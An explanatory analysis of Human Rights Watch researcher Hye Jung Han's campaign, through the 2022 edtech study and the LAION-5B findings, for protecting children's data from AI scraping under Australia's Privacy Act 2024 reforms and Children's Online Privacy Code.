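# Hye Jung Han's campaign for children's data protection in Australia's Privacy Act and Children's Online Privacy Code

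## Han's evidence on Australian children's data, and the law she wanted changed

Hye Jung Han is a researcher and advocate specialising in technology in the Children's Rights Division of Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses. According to her HRW staff page, *Hye Jung Han*, she previously advised UNICEF teams on the ethical use of data. Two of her investigations concern Australian children. In 2022 she examined the software that governments recommended for online lessons during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in July 2024 she reported that a dataset used to train AI image generators contained links to photos of Australian children.

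Both investigations led to calls for new law, and from 2024 those calls centred on the Children's Online Privacy Code (the Code), a binding instrument under Australia's Privacy Act 1988. The Code is to set out how certain online services must handle the personal information of people under 18. Han has also discussed the subject with Australian audiences in a radio interview on Triple R's *Byte Into IT* (2025) and in a public conversation listed by What's On Melbourne. In July 2026, with the Code still in draft, Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) repeated the central demand, an explicit ban on the scraping (automated bulk copying from websites) of children's photos and personal data for AI training.

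### The 2022 study of classroom software

Human Rights Watch (2022) announced the results of the first investigation on 25 May 2022. It had reviewed 164 education technology products that 49 governments endorsed during school closures, and found that 146 of them (89 percent) may have surveilled children and harvested their data. The revised text of the study, *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (Human Rights Watch, 2022), changes the count to 145 of 163 products, which is also 89 percent.

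Australia leaves most decisions about school software to its states, so HRW looked only at the two most populous, New South Wales and Victoria. When an education ministry, in Australia or elsewhere, had recommended a long list of products, HRW used a random number generator to pick at most ten.

HRW tested apps and websites differently, which affects how much the Australian findings prove. It used static analysis on 73 Android apps, taking apart each app's code to see what the app could do, and checked the results with two automated scanners. It also commissioned a specialist, Esther Onfroy of the Defensive Lab Agency, to run dynamic analysis on eight apps, operating each one and recording what data left the phone and where it went. For websites, HRW used Blacklight, a tool from the news organisation The Markup that visits a page as a simulated user, tests for seven kinds of surveillance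 and logs what the page sends to known advertising companies. Human Rights Watch's *Explore the data* explains that the testers routed their connection through the country whose government had recommended the product, because sites can behave differently in different countries.

A Blacklight result therefore records something a website did on a particular day in 2021. A static result is weaker evidence because an app may contain code that never runs, and HRW acknowledges that the method can produce false positives. Most of HRW's findings about the Australian apps come from static analysis.

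Sources differ on the number of Australian products. The University of Wollongong's *Edtech is treating students like products*, by three education researchers, counts ten reviewed products in use in Australian schools, six of which the two departments had endorsed. EducationHQ, a news site for teachers, also gives the number six, but for endorsed products that raised concerns. HRW's own tables and data index name eight. The details for one of them, ClickView, come from a summary of HRW's tests in *Response to the OAIC’s Children’s Online Privacy Code Issues Paper* (2025), a submission by Reset.Tech Australia, a policy research organisation that has long campaigned for the Code.

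| Product | State | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | NSW | Ability to read precise location, Wi-Fi network names and contacts |
| Zoom | NSW | The same abilities, with no mention of location in its privacy policy |
| Adobe Connect | NSW | Google Analytics code with possible access to the phone number |
| Minecraft: Education Edition | Victoria | Ability to collect the phone's advertising ID and its permanent Wi-Fi hardware address |
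| Cisco Webex | Victoria | Ability to collect the advertising ID, precise location, Wi-Fi network names and contacts |
| Education Perfect: Science | Victoria | Key logging, and a Facebook tracking pixel |
| ClickView | Victoria | One third-party tracker, Google Analytics |
| Stile Education | Victoria | No third-party ad trackers |

An advertising ID is a number that lets advertisers follow one device from app to app. A user can normally reset it, but a company that pairs it with a hardware address can still recognise the device afterwards, a practice known as ID bridging. Key logging captures what a person types into a form before they submit it. The Education Perfect result is probably the most serious in the table, since Blacklight observed it on a website made for school students. Stile Education, which teaches the same subject, used no ad trackers.

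The companies contested several findings. Cisco told HRW that Webex collects neither advertising IDs nor precise location. Microsoft denied ID bridging, and told iTnews (*Edtech vendors invaded student privacy*) that HRW's conclusions were inaccurate or came from unofficial builds of Minecraft for Android. Some details changed after publication. iTnews at first reported that Minecraft collected precise location, but HRW's current tables don't list it. Reset.Tech Australia was still repeating the location claim in July 2025, so it is safer to check the Australian results against the revised tables.

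iTnews reported that both education departments had promised to investigate. A department spokesperson then told The Canberra Times that no student data from New South Wales had been compromised, and that the department was talking to the providers to make sure they protected data as agreed. In February 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Some Governments, Companies Take Steps to Protect Children* reported that both states had opened investigations into their authorised learning platforms.

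More recent work suggests that the problem outlasted the pandemic. An audit of nearly 200 school-endorsed apps, led by UNSW (2026), found that most began collecting children's data within seconds, often contradicting their own privacy policies. In June 2026 the state's Auditor-General published *Security and privacy of student information* (2026). The department expects schools to share only limited student information with learning apps, but EducationHQ reported that the department cannot tell whether they do.

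Han used the study to call for new laws well before AI training became part of her argument. When Human Rights Watch (2022) released the technical evidence that July, she said, "Governments should adopt and enforce modern child data protection laws". Her target then was advertising. The companies at fault supplied classroom products or the code inside them, so a government that wanted to act knew whom to regulate.

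### 190 photos in LAION-5B

The second investigation concerned companies and researchers with no such connection to the child. The German nonprofit LAION assembled LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to web images with captions, and developers have used it to train image generators. Developers follow the links to download copies of the pictures, which the dataset does not contain.

Human Rights Watch (HRW) reported in *Australia*, a July 2024 press release, that it had found links to 190 photos of Australian children from every state and territory. The photos range from newborns still attached to the umbilical cord to girls in swimsuits at a school swimming carnival. Some captions or web addresses contain the child's name, and many entries reveal the time and place of the photo. One photo shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural. Its caption gives their full names, their ages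 and the name of their preschool in Perth. HRW could find no information about the boys anywhere else on the internet.

First Nations children also appear, with captions identifying them as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. A permanent copy can do particular harm in these communities, because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning.

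Families and children had posted some of the photos on personal blogs and on photo- and video-sharing sites. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. Some had been online for a decade before LAION-5B existed. One image is a frame from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", so it did not appear in YouTube's search. HRW concluded that many of the pictures had previously had "a measure of privacy", while LAION insisted that everything in the dataset was on the public internet. An unlisted video fits both descriptions, since strangers are unlikely to find it but anyone with the link can watch it.

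HRW based the figure of 190 on a small sample. It wrote that it had reviewed fewer than 0.0001 percent of the 5.85 billion images and captions in the dataset, which means fewer than 5,850 entries. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described "a sample of 5,850 links", which appears to treat this upper limit as the actual count. HRW gave no exact number.

HRW also did not explain in the release how it chose the entries, although in 2022 it had published its selection rule, including the type of random number generator. LAION told Information Age that the sample was "handpicked" and could not support serious conclusions.

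The arithmetic suggests that LAION was right about the handpicking. Suppose HRW had drawn 5,850 entries at random and found 190 photos of Australian children, or 3.2 percent. The same rate across all 5.85 billion entries would give about 190 million photos. That is about seven identifiable childhood photos for each of Australia's roughly 27 million residents, adults included, and a smaller sample would make the estimate even higher. HRW much more likely searched for Australian material, perhaps by place or school name, and examined the results.

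The search showed that the photos were in the dataset, as LAION itself confirmed, but it cannot give a total. Estimating a total from a sample requires knowing how likely each entry was to be included, and a search favours the entries it is looking for by an unknown factor. The figure of 190 is therefore a minimum. HRW also called it a likely "significant undercount", which seems reasonable, since that would be wrong only if a review of a few thousand entries had caught nearly every such photo. But this judgment is based on how searches work and doesn't indicate whether the true number is in the thousands or the millions.

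The count also doesn't show which AI models were trained on these photos. Developers often train on filtered portions of LAION-5B, and some links stop working before anyone downloads the photo.

The missing total may matter less for changing the law than for deciding how much money and effort to spend on enforcement. A legislator deciding whether to prohibit a practice mainly needs to know that it happens and that careful families cannot reliably avoid it. The Perth caption and the unlisted video are good evidence of both.

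### The Privacy Act and the promise of a code

The Privacy Act is the federal law on how organisations handle personal information. It applies to "APP entities", which include federal agencies and many private organisations but not most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. It does not cover state authorities, so the education departments in Han's 2022 study are subject to state privacy laws, even where the companies that supply their software are subject to the federal Act. The regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

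The Act centres on 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). APP 1 requires organisations to be open about how they manage personal information. APP 3 covers collection, APP 6 use and disclosure, APP 8 transfers overseas and APP 11 security, while APPs 12 and 13 let people see and correct what an organisation holds about them. The principles are deliberately general, with terms such as "reasonable steps" and "reasonably necessary" that each organisation must interpret for its own business.

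An APP code sets out how a named class of APP entities must apply one or more of the principles, and it may add requirements that do not conflict with them. Once the OAIC has registered a code, breaching it counts as an interference with privacy under the Act, just as breaching an APP does. A code can therefore be stricter than the APPs, but it can bind only entities the Act covers.

Before the reforms, the Act had no specific rules for children. According to an early 2024 account by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organisation could rely on a child's consent only if the child had the capacity to give it, which the organisation itself judged. The OAIC advised that an organisation could presume capacity over the age of 15 if it was impractical to assess people individually. This guidance is of some use to a company signing up a teenager, but it does little for a preschooler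 whose photo a stranger's software has copied from a school website, because nobody asks for consent.

The idea of a children's code had several sources. In 2019, the competition regulator's Digital Platforms Inquiry raised the need for better protection of children's privacy, and the Coalition government announced a review of the Privacy Act. Reset.Tech Australia and several children's organisations have campaigned for a code since 2020. The University of Wollongong researchers supported the idea in 2022, in direct response to Han's study, and pointed to the existing codes in Britain and Ireland.

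The Attorney-General's Department published its review of the Act in February 2023, and the government responded that September. According to the IAPP, the government fully agreed to define a child as anyone under 18 and to introduce a code for online services "likely to be accessed by children", aligned with the British code as far as possible. It agreed only in principle to other proposals, including a ban on trading in children's personal information and a duty to consider the child's best interests when judging whether a use of their data is fair and reasonable. Children's privacy advocates soon complained about the "extensive process" in an open letter to ministers.

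The promise of a Code came about nine months before HRW published the LAION-5B findings, so the photos cannot have prompted it. The 2022 study is more likely to have had some influence, since IAPP cited it among the reasons for reform and Reset.Tech Australia later used it to argue that the Code should cover classroom software. But the September 2023 commitments that IAPP lists deal with consent, marketing, targeting and the sale of data, and none of them mentions scraping or AI training.

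## What Han asked for, and the argument behind it

In the July 2024 press release, Han's own request was broad. She wanted the government to "urgently adopt laws to protect children's data from AI-fueled misuse". The specific demands come from the text around her quotations, so they are the institutional position of Human Rights Watch. There were five:

1. The Code should protect the best interests of the child, and children's "full range of rights", whenever an organisation collects, processes, uses or keeps their data. The best-interests standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's interests a primary consideration in decisions affecting the child.
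2. The Code should prohibit "scraping children's personal data into AI systems".
3. It should also prohibit the "nonconsensual digital replication or manipulation of children's likenesses".
4. It should give children who experience harm "mechanisms to seek meaningful justice and remedy".
5. Any regulation of AI should include data privacy protections "for everyone, and especially for children".

HRW wanted a best-interests standard for children's data in general and a prohibition on scraping it. Applying a best-interests standard requires judgment, so a developer could argue that its use of children's photos serves children, and a company training software to spot rare childhood diseases might be right. A prohibition rules out that argument, and HRW proposed no exception for medicine or research.

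Han has said she is concerned with all of children's rights online, including access to information, and not only privacy. This rules out the simplest way to protect children's data, which is to keep children off the services that collect it.

The fifth demand goes beyond children. Han returned to it two months later in Human Rights Watch's *Australia Commits to Protecting Children’s Privacy Online* (2024), written on the day the government introduced the 2024 bill. She complained that adults would have to "wait and see", because the government had dropped, weakened or postponed many of its wider proposals when trade groups resisted. There is also a practical reason to protect everyone. A rule that covers only children obliges a scraper to work out which of several billion pictures show someone under 18, and the obvious way to do that is to run age-estimation software on every face. In the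 same article, Han also asked the OAIC to consult children when it drafted the Code.

### Scraping and training

A ban on training would cover cases that a ban on scraping alone would miss, because scraping is only one way to get the data. Under a scraping ban, a photo-sharing platform could still train a model on the pictures its users have uploaded. A developer could still buy pictures from a photo agency to train on, or train its next model on copies it downloaded years ago.

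A scraping ban does have the advantage of protecting the child earlier, when the picture is copied, whatever the scraper does with it afterwards. Website operators can also sometimes see bulk copying in their server logs, whereas training happens inside a company, where outsiders can rarely check what went into a model.

HRW's wording combines the two ideas but still starts from scraping. If any of HRW's demands covers a platform's use of its own photos, it is the more general best-interests demand.

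The wording also leaves open who counts as the scraper. Common Crawl crawls the web and publishes a free index, LAION compiles its list of links from that index, and developers download the pictures. A ban that covered only downloading would leave the list lawful.

### From a family photo to a convincing fake

HRW's case for the ban has four steps. The first is that AI developers collect photos that families shared with only a few people. HRW could not find many of the 190 photos through an online search, and some did not appear on the publicly accessible versions of the sites that hosted them. HRW also noted that the dataset included the frame from the unlisted video even though YouTube's terms of service prohibit most harvesting of identifiable faces. YouTube did not respond to HRW's request for comment. This step is well supported, and it suggests that a platform's terms of service protect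 children no more reliably than privacy settings do.

The second step in the argument is that a trained model can leak its training data. HRW wrote that models, including those trained on LAION-5B, can reproduce identical copies of their training material, and that people have repeatedly broken the guardrails meant to prevent this. LAION disputed that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim.

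Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already tested the question in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, and generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data. The 175 million resulting pictures included 109 near-copies of training images, more than half of them photographs of a recognisable person. So leakage does happen, but "identical" is too strong a word for the copies, and leaks were very rare even among the images most likely to leak.

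Duplication greatly affects whether a model copies an image. The images that Carlini and colleagues recovered had typically appeared in the training data a hundred times or more. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found that image models learn to produce good new pictures well before they start to copy old ones, and that this delay grows with the size of the training set. A model trained on a very large collection may therefore never start copying most of its images.

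This creates a difficulty for HRW, because the first two steps of its argument tend to apply to different photos. A family has a strong claim to privacy over a photo it posted once on a little-read blog, but that photo is unlikely to have been duplicated often enough for a model to memorise it. A model is more likely to reproduce a school's publicity photo that appears on many pages, but that photo was less private to begin with. HRW did not report recovering any of the 190 photos from a model. The risk that a generator will reproduce one of them is probably small, though nobody can rule it out for a particular family.

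Third, HRW argued that deleting a photo from a dataset does not delete it from a model already trained on it, and that current models "cannot forget". The first claim is correct, because training adjusts a model's internal numbers, and later changes to the dataset's list of links do not affect them. The second is too absolute, because a developer can retrain a model from scratch without the photo, though this is expensive. Researchers have also developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen person or subject.

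These methods have not been dependable. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues showed in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) that a model can recover an erased concept when someone trains it further on unrelated images. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). Even after a developer has removed every trace of the deleted material, a model can generate something resembling it because the model has learned general patterns from other examples. Developers also can't recall copies of an openly released model that people have already downloaded. HRW's practical conclusion, that the law should act before training, still holds despite the overstatement.

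The fourth step is that models make convincing fakes. HRW wrote that training on photos of real children enables models to clone "any child" from a handful of photos or even one. If that is right, the victim's photos need not be in the training data. Training gives a model the general ability to draw a realistic child, but the likeness of a particular child usually comes from a photo the abuser supplies.

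HRW tried to connect the two by arguing that photos of Australian children in LAION-5B help models produce realistic pictures of Australian children. They probably do help slightly, but a generator trained only on children from other countries could still fake an Australian girl from her own profile picture. An Australian ban on scraping would therefore do little to prevent that abuse unless many other countries adopted one too. The connection is much closer for survivors of sexual abuse whose images were in LAION-5B. HRW reported that people had used LAION-trained tools to generate new explicit imagery of those children.

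The first and third steps therefore best justify the scraping ban. A company takes a child's photo without asking, and neither the child nor the company can easily undo the result. For deepfakes, the most important demand is the ban on manipulating a child's likeness, because it applies wherever the photo came from.

### LAION's reply and the cleaned dataset

LAION confirmed HRW's findings on 1 June 2024 and promised to remove the photos from the dataset. It also urged HRW to contact the children or their guardians and encourage them to take the photos off the public web, saying this "will help prevent its recirculation". HRW at first paraphrased this reply, then corrected the release on 3 July to quote it directly.

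LAION had a reasonable technical point that deleting a link from its list leaves the photo online for other crawlers to find, while deleting the photo itself prevents future downloads through any list that links to it. LAION could also say that HRW could inspect the dataset only because LAION had published it, whereas commercial developers often keep their training data secret.

As a policy, though, the advice places a heavy burden on families. Schools and hired photographers had posted some of the pictures, and a parent who doesn't know a photo is online cannot ask for its removal. Han had already rejected making families responsible when HRW reported similar findings about Brazilian children. She said children and parents should not have to protect themselves against a technology that nobody can fully guard against, and that LAION should keep children's data out of its datasets and regularly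 scan for it.

Two months after the Australian findings, LAION released a new version of the dataset, mainly in response to a different problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, had reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION had taken the dataset offline. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) announced Re-LAION-5B, which it called the first dataset of its kind "thoroughly cleaned" of known links to such material. LAION had checked the entries against lists of known links and image hashes, which are short codes computed from files that let software recognise a known picture without anyone having to look at it.

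The check led LAION to remove 2,236 links, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* noted that many of them had probably stopped working already. The new dataset has 5.5 billion entries and comes in two versions, one of which leaves out more of the sexual and otherwise unsafe content. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new release and delete the entries that LAION removed, but LAION cannot make them do so.

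HRW's part in this is unclear. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) lists it among the organisations that LAION said it had worked with. But in the highlights of its announcement, LAION credits the work to a partnership with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Center for Child Protection. HRW may simply have supplied the links it had found.

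Whatever its role, the method could not have met HRW's wider concern, because a hash list of abuse material covers only pictures that investigators have already identified as abuse. Ordinary photos of children, such as a toddler at preschool or a girl at a swimming carnival, would have stayed in the dataset unless somebody reported them one by one. LAION's staff also knew that its filters might miss some abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* quotes the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, telling a researcher that LAION had tried to eliminate illegal links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

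### Deepfakes of schoolchildren

HRW's recent Australian example of the harm was a June 2024 case in which about 50 girls from Melbourne reported that someone had taken photos from their social media profiles, used AI to turn them into sexually explicit deepfakes, and circulated the results online. HRW did not identify the tool or say what its developer had trained it on. The case is strong evidence of what a person can do with a child's photo and an image generator, but it does not show that the girls' photos were in LAION-5B, or that removing them from the dataset would have helped.

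Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, had already introduced a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes of adults made or shared without consent. He noted that the Criminal Code would continue to treat such images of children as child abuse material. HRW replied that this approach missed "the deeper problem", because children's personal data remained unprotected.

The government had the stronger argument on sexual images. If the Melbourne images were as the girls described them, they were already illegal, and the bill dealt with a real gap in the protection of adults. HRW's objection is stronger for non-sexual deepfakes. Neither the bill nor the child abuse offences would cover a fake video of a child shouting racist abuse or confessing to theft, for example. HRW wanted a rule against manipulating a real child's likeness into "any kind of deepfake". It also wanted controls on the data itself,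 whereas a criminal offence generally applies after somebody has made or shared the image.

By 2026 schools had become a visible source of the pictures. On 28 July the eSafety commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, issued an advisory urging schools to review how they share images online. Between January and March the commissioner had received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that used images from official school websites and social media pages to target schools and their staff. Much of the content was AI-generated, including sexualised deepfakes and face swaps of children and staff. The figure is a count of reports about accounts, so the number of children affected can't be worked out from it.

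Human Rights Watch (2026) responded with a statement that does not quote Han, so its words are best attributed to the organisation. Besides the explicit ban on scraping, HRW again asked for a ban on the digital replication or manipulation of children's likenesses, but without the word "nonconsensual". Read literally, the new wording would stop a 16-year-old from agreeing to appear as an animated character in a film. HRW may only have been shortening its earlier demand, but a legislator would have to decide whether the ban covers consensual uses. HRW did not repeat the calls for remedies or for wider AI regulation in this statement.

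HRW presented the advisory as evidence of the risk in leaving scraping legal, but the connection is less direct than this suggests. The ban on manipulation better fits someone who copies a few pictures from a school's Instagram page and puts them through a face-swapping tool, since that person is not scraping in bulk or training a model. HRW also wrote that it had documented in 2024 that children's photos "had been scraped and used to train AI models". This claim goes further than its evidence, because HRW had not traced any photo to a particular model.

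### HRW in the official consultations

HRW made these demands in press releases and statements. The published lists of formal submissions on the Code do not include one from HRW.

The OAIC asked for written submissions on the Code twice, and HRW is not on either published list, though both lists are incomplete. In 2025 the OAIC received 61 submissions on an issues paper, and OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code consultation for industry, civil society, academia* (2025) lists 58 of them, including those from Google, Meta, UNICEF Australia and Digital Rights Watch. In 2026 it received 135 unique written submissions on the exposure draft, the version of the Code it published for comment that March. OAIC's *Draft Children’s Online Privacy Code consultation for industry, civil society, academia* lists only some of these. HRW could also have contributed without a written submission, either at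 the OAIC's 2025 workshop for 70 academic and civil society representatives or at one of its 14 roundtables in 2026.

HRW's participation in the earlier stages is unconfirmed. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee (2024) received 75 submissions on the 2024 bill. The first 20 on Parliament's list include Reset.Tech Australia and Children and Media Australia, but not HRW. It is also unconfirmed whether HRW took part in the Privacy Act review. The Attorney-General's Department's *Published responses* page for the 2023 review report contains 428 responses, but the department published responses only with the respondent's consent, so HRW could have responded without being listed.

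In February 2024, Digital Rights Watch (2024) and 21 other groups sent ministers an open letter calling for faster privacy reform. HRW did not sign the letter, but the groups cited its 2022 classroom study as evidence that companies had put millions of Australian children at risk of surveillance, and argued that families had no way to opt out.

Reset.Tech Australia made the most detailed use of HRW's tests in July 2025, when it attached a summary of the results for five Victorian products to its submission on the issues paper. The summary, which cites Han's 2022 report, lists 11 third-party trackers and ten software development kits (ready-made code from other companies that developers build into their apps). Education Perfect had all 11 trackers, and Minecraft: Education Edition had seven of the kits, including advertising code from Google and Facebook. Reset.Tech Australia took Stile Education's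 clean result as proof that a school product can respect privacy.

The summary presents data that Minecraft and Webex could collect as data they did collect, but it still helps the case for covering classroom software in the Code. Reset.Tech Australia argued that such software is "functionally compulsory" because a pupil who refuses to use it may fall behind. It also reported a YouGov poll of 1,500 adults in which 83 percent supported including the software in the Code.

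In that submission, Reset.Tech Australia asked for two outcomes from the Code, a right for children to delete their data and a presumption against using it for targeted advertising. AI training was not the submission's focus. A right to deletion would help a child whose photo a company still holds, but it would not stop another company from scraping the photo before it was deleted.

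## How the 2024 bill and Act answered her

Mark Dreyfus introduced the 2024 bill on 12 September, about ten weeks after HRW published its findings on the photos. The bill required the OAIC to write the Code, defined a child as anyone under 18, gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, and criminalised doxxing, the malicious release of someone's personal data online. In his speech to Parliament, *Privacy And Other Legislation Amendment Bill*, Dreyfus (2024) called children "particularly vulnerable" online and cited an estimate that around 72 million pieces of data are collected about each child by the age of 13, but he did not mention scraping or AI training.

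### What the Code must and may contain

The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (2024) added section 26GC to the Privacy Act, and that section contains the OAIC's instructions for the Code. The Code must deal with "one or more" of the APPs and set out how they "are to be applied or complied with in relation to the privacy of children". Like any APP code, it may add its own requirements, and it may set different rules for different kinds of organisation, information and activity. The OAIC could therefore write a stricter rule for training AI on a child's photo than for storing the photo.

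The Code automatically binds social media, messaging and other internet services that children are likely to use, except health services. A company that compiles training data might not run any such service. But the OAIC can bind other APP entities by naming them in the Code, or exempt entities that the Code would otherwise bind.

Section 26GC does not mention scraping or AI training, and neither do the provisions on doxxing and the right to sue. The Act's rule on automated decisions applies from 10 December 2026. An organisation that uses personal information in a computer program to make decisions that significantly affect people must then describe this in its privacy policy. The rule covers a program that refuses someone a benefit, for example, but not the use of that person's photo to build an image generator.

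The government's explanatory memorandum, as quoted by the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, illustrates the Code with privacy notices that use graphics, video and audio so that children can understand them. It mentions "new and emerging technologies" only as a reason for having APP codes in general. Clearer notices would not protect children from scraping, because a child whose data is scraped never sees a notice.

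### Han's verdict on the day

In her article for Human Rights Watch that day, Han was most pleased that the government had chosen an independent regulator with enforcement powers to write the Code. She argued that Australia had long let companies write and oversee their own rules, and that this had produced "drastically weaker protections".

She was right that this was a change. Griffiths and McGovern (2024), in *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament, explain that an industry body could previously write an APP code on its own initiative or at the OAIC's request. The OAIC could write one itself only if its request had failed or it had decided not to register the industry's version. The explanatory memorandum gave much the same reason for the new arrangement as Han did, which was to avoid industry bias and "conflicting commercial interests".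 Reset.Tech Australia, in *Welcoming the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, was also pleased that industry would no longer be "holding the drafting pen". Industry bodies can still write other APP codes.

Han overstated what the bill did for the best interests of the child. She wrote that the government had kept its promise to make companies uphold this standard, but section 26GC does not contain it, and in 2023 the government had agreed to such a duty only in principle. The OAIC would decide in the Code whether companies had to meet the standard.

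Han had complained that resistance by trade groups delayed protections for adults. Griffiths and McGovern report that the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Australian Industry Group and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia all welcomed the lack of new regulatory burdens in the bill. It kept the exemptions for small businesses and employee records, and the Chamber approved of further consultation on the more far-reaching proposals. The groups had an arguable case, since a small firm that suddenly had to comply with all 13 APPs would face costs that a large company can absorb more easily.

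But the trade groups did not all want the same thing. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, was disappointed that the small business exemption remained and wanted every business to be accountable "regardless of size". Both it and the Tech Council wanted Australia to adopt the European distinction between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on their behalf. The groups' reactions are consistent with Han's explanation for the delay but don't prove it.

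Dreyfus gave a different reason, calling the bill a first tranche and saying the government was proceeding carefully to balance privacy protections "alongside other impacts". The review had proposed 89 changes to legislation. The government had fully agreed to 25 of them and agreed to another 56 only in principle. According to the Senate committee, the bill would implement 23 of the 25. The government was therefore keeping most of its firm promises, which partly supports Dreyfus's explanation, although a reader of the 2023 response could reasonably have expected more of the 56 to follow soon.

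Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner at the OAIC, welcomed the bill but called further reform "urgent". She too wanted the Act to cover small businesses.

### The Senate inquiry and the final Act

The Senate sent the bill to its committee on 19 September 2024, and the committee held its only public hearing on 22 October. Its November report, Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024), recommended passing the bill with changes. The committee recommended giving the public at least 60 days to comment on a draft of the Code and requiring the OAIC to consult industry bodies while developing it.

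Parliament adopted the 60 days in full. It also added industry bodies to the list of those the OAIC "may" consult, although the committee had recommended making this consultation a requirement. Children are on the same list, so consulting them is also optional, although Han had asked the OAIC to do so and the review of the Privacy Act had proposed making it compulsory. The only bodies the OAIC must consult are the eSafety Commissioner and the National Children's Commissioner, though it must also consider public submissions.

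In Parliament, Coalition senator Paul Scarr objected that the inquiry into the bill had been too short and wanted to remove the right to sue from the bill until there had been more consultation. David Shoebridge of the Greens called the reforms "extraordinarily unambitious" and regretted the lack of a general test of whether a use of data is fair and reasonable.

According to Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* (2024), the Senate passed the bill on 28 November with 35 government amendments, and the House of Representatives accepted them the next day. Parliament's record and the Act itself both give 10 December 2024 as the date of Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. Some accounts differ by a day, possibly because most of the Act took effect on 11 December.

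Han's article also gives the wrong impression of the deadline for the Code. She wrote that the government had given the regulator "three years and AU$3 million", but Dreyfus had described A$3 million in funding over three years. Under section 26GC, the OAIC has 24 months, starting on the day of Royal Assent, to develop and register the Code, so the last day is 9 December 2026.

Measured against HRW's five demands of July 2024, the Act left most of the work to the OAIC or to later laws.

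| Demand | Result | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests and full range of rights | Left to the Code | No mention of either in section 26GC |
| Ban on scraping children's data into AI systems | Absent, though the Code could restrict it | A power to add requirements consistent with the APPs |
| Ban on nonconsensual manipulation of likenesses | Mostly absent | Doxxing offences and a right to sue that may cover some cases |
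| Justice and remedy for children | Partly met | The right to sue, and stronger enforcement by the OAIC |
| Privacy for everyone in AI regulation | Mostly absent | Disclosure of automated decisions |

The doxxing offences do little about scraping, as the Perth photo shows. The LAION-5B entry for the two boys revealed their names, photo and place of education, all of which the Act counts as personal data. But the main offence, which carries up to six years in prison, applies only to someone who publishes the data in a way that reasonable people would regard as "menacing or harassing", and LAION's list did not meet that test. A person who posts a humiliating deepfake of a girl with her name and school probably commits the offence.

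Before the bill, the OAIC could seek penalties only for serious or repeated interferences with privacy. The bill added a penalty of up to A$3.3 million for less serious breaches by companies, and allowed federal courts to order compensation after finding a breach. These powers will also apply to breaches of the Code, but a family that wants to use them has to persuade the OAIC to act.

### Suing over a scraped photo

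The right to sue, known as the statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy, began on 10 June 2025. It lets a person go to court without waiting for the OAIC, and it applies to individuals and small businesses as well as APP entities. A child whose photo a developer scraped would have to prove five things.

1. The developer intruded on the child's seclusion or misused information about the child.
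2. A person in the child's position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
3. The invasion was intentional or reckless.
4. It was serious.
5. The public interest in the child's privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

Misuse is fairly easy to prove, because the Act defines it to include collecting information. The expectation of privacy depends on the photo. A court may consider the child's age, the purpose of the invasion and how public the information already was. The teenagers in the unlisted YouTube video would have a better claim than a pupil whose school put a picture on its home page.

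Intent is a more serious obstacle, since carelessness is not enough and someone who downloads billions of pictures does not usually choose any particular child. Recklessness, which under the Criminal Code means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, is the more promising argument. HRW's findings support it, because a developer that scrapes the web today cannot easily claim not to know that it will collect family photos.

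The child doesn't have to prove damage but must show that the invasion was serious. A judge may consider how much distress or harm to dignity it was likely to cause, and may not find one ordinary photo that a model never reproduces serious enough. An entry that reveals a small child's name and preschool would support a stronger claim.

The Senate's amendments made the public-interest test harder for plaintiffs. Under the original bill, a child would have had to show that the public interest in their privacy outweighed a competing public interest only if the defendant produced evidence of one. Under the Act, the child must prove this in every case. The developer can rely on interests such as artistic expression or public health, and public health may be persuasive if the model is for medical use. The developer can also argue, as a defence, that a parent who posted the picture publicly gave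 implied consent.

AI companies have no exemption of their own, but some other defendants do. Journalists are exempt for journalistic material, and police and intelligence agencies are also exempt. Government bodies are exempt when they perform their functions in good faith, which would often protect a state school that posts pupils' photos. Nobody can sue a person who was under 18 at the time of the invasion of privacy.

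Timing and geography would also make it harder for the children HRW found to sue. LAION collected the links to their photos before June 2024, at least a year before the right to sue existed, so a claim would probably have to concern a later download or use. A child has until the age of 21 to sue, which leaves the youngest plenty of time. The Privacy Act's rule on conduct overseas does not apply to the tort, so a family suing a German nonprofit or an American developer would have to rely on the courts' ordinary rules about foreign defendants.

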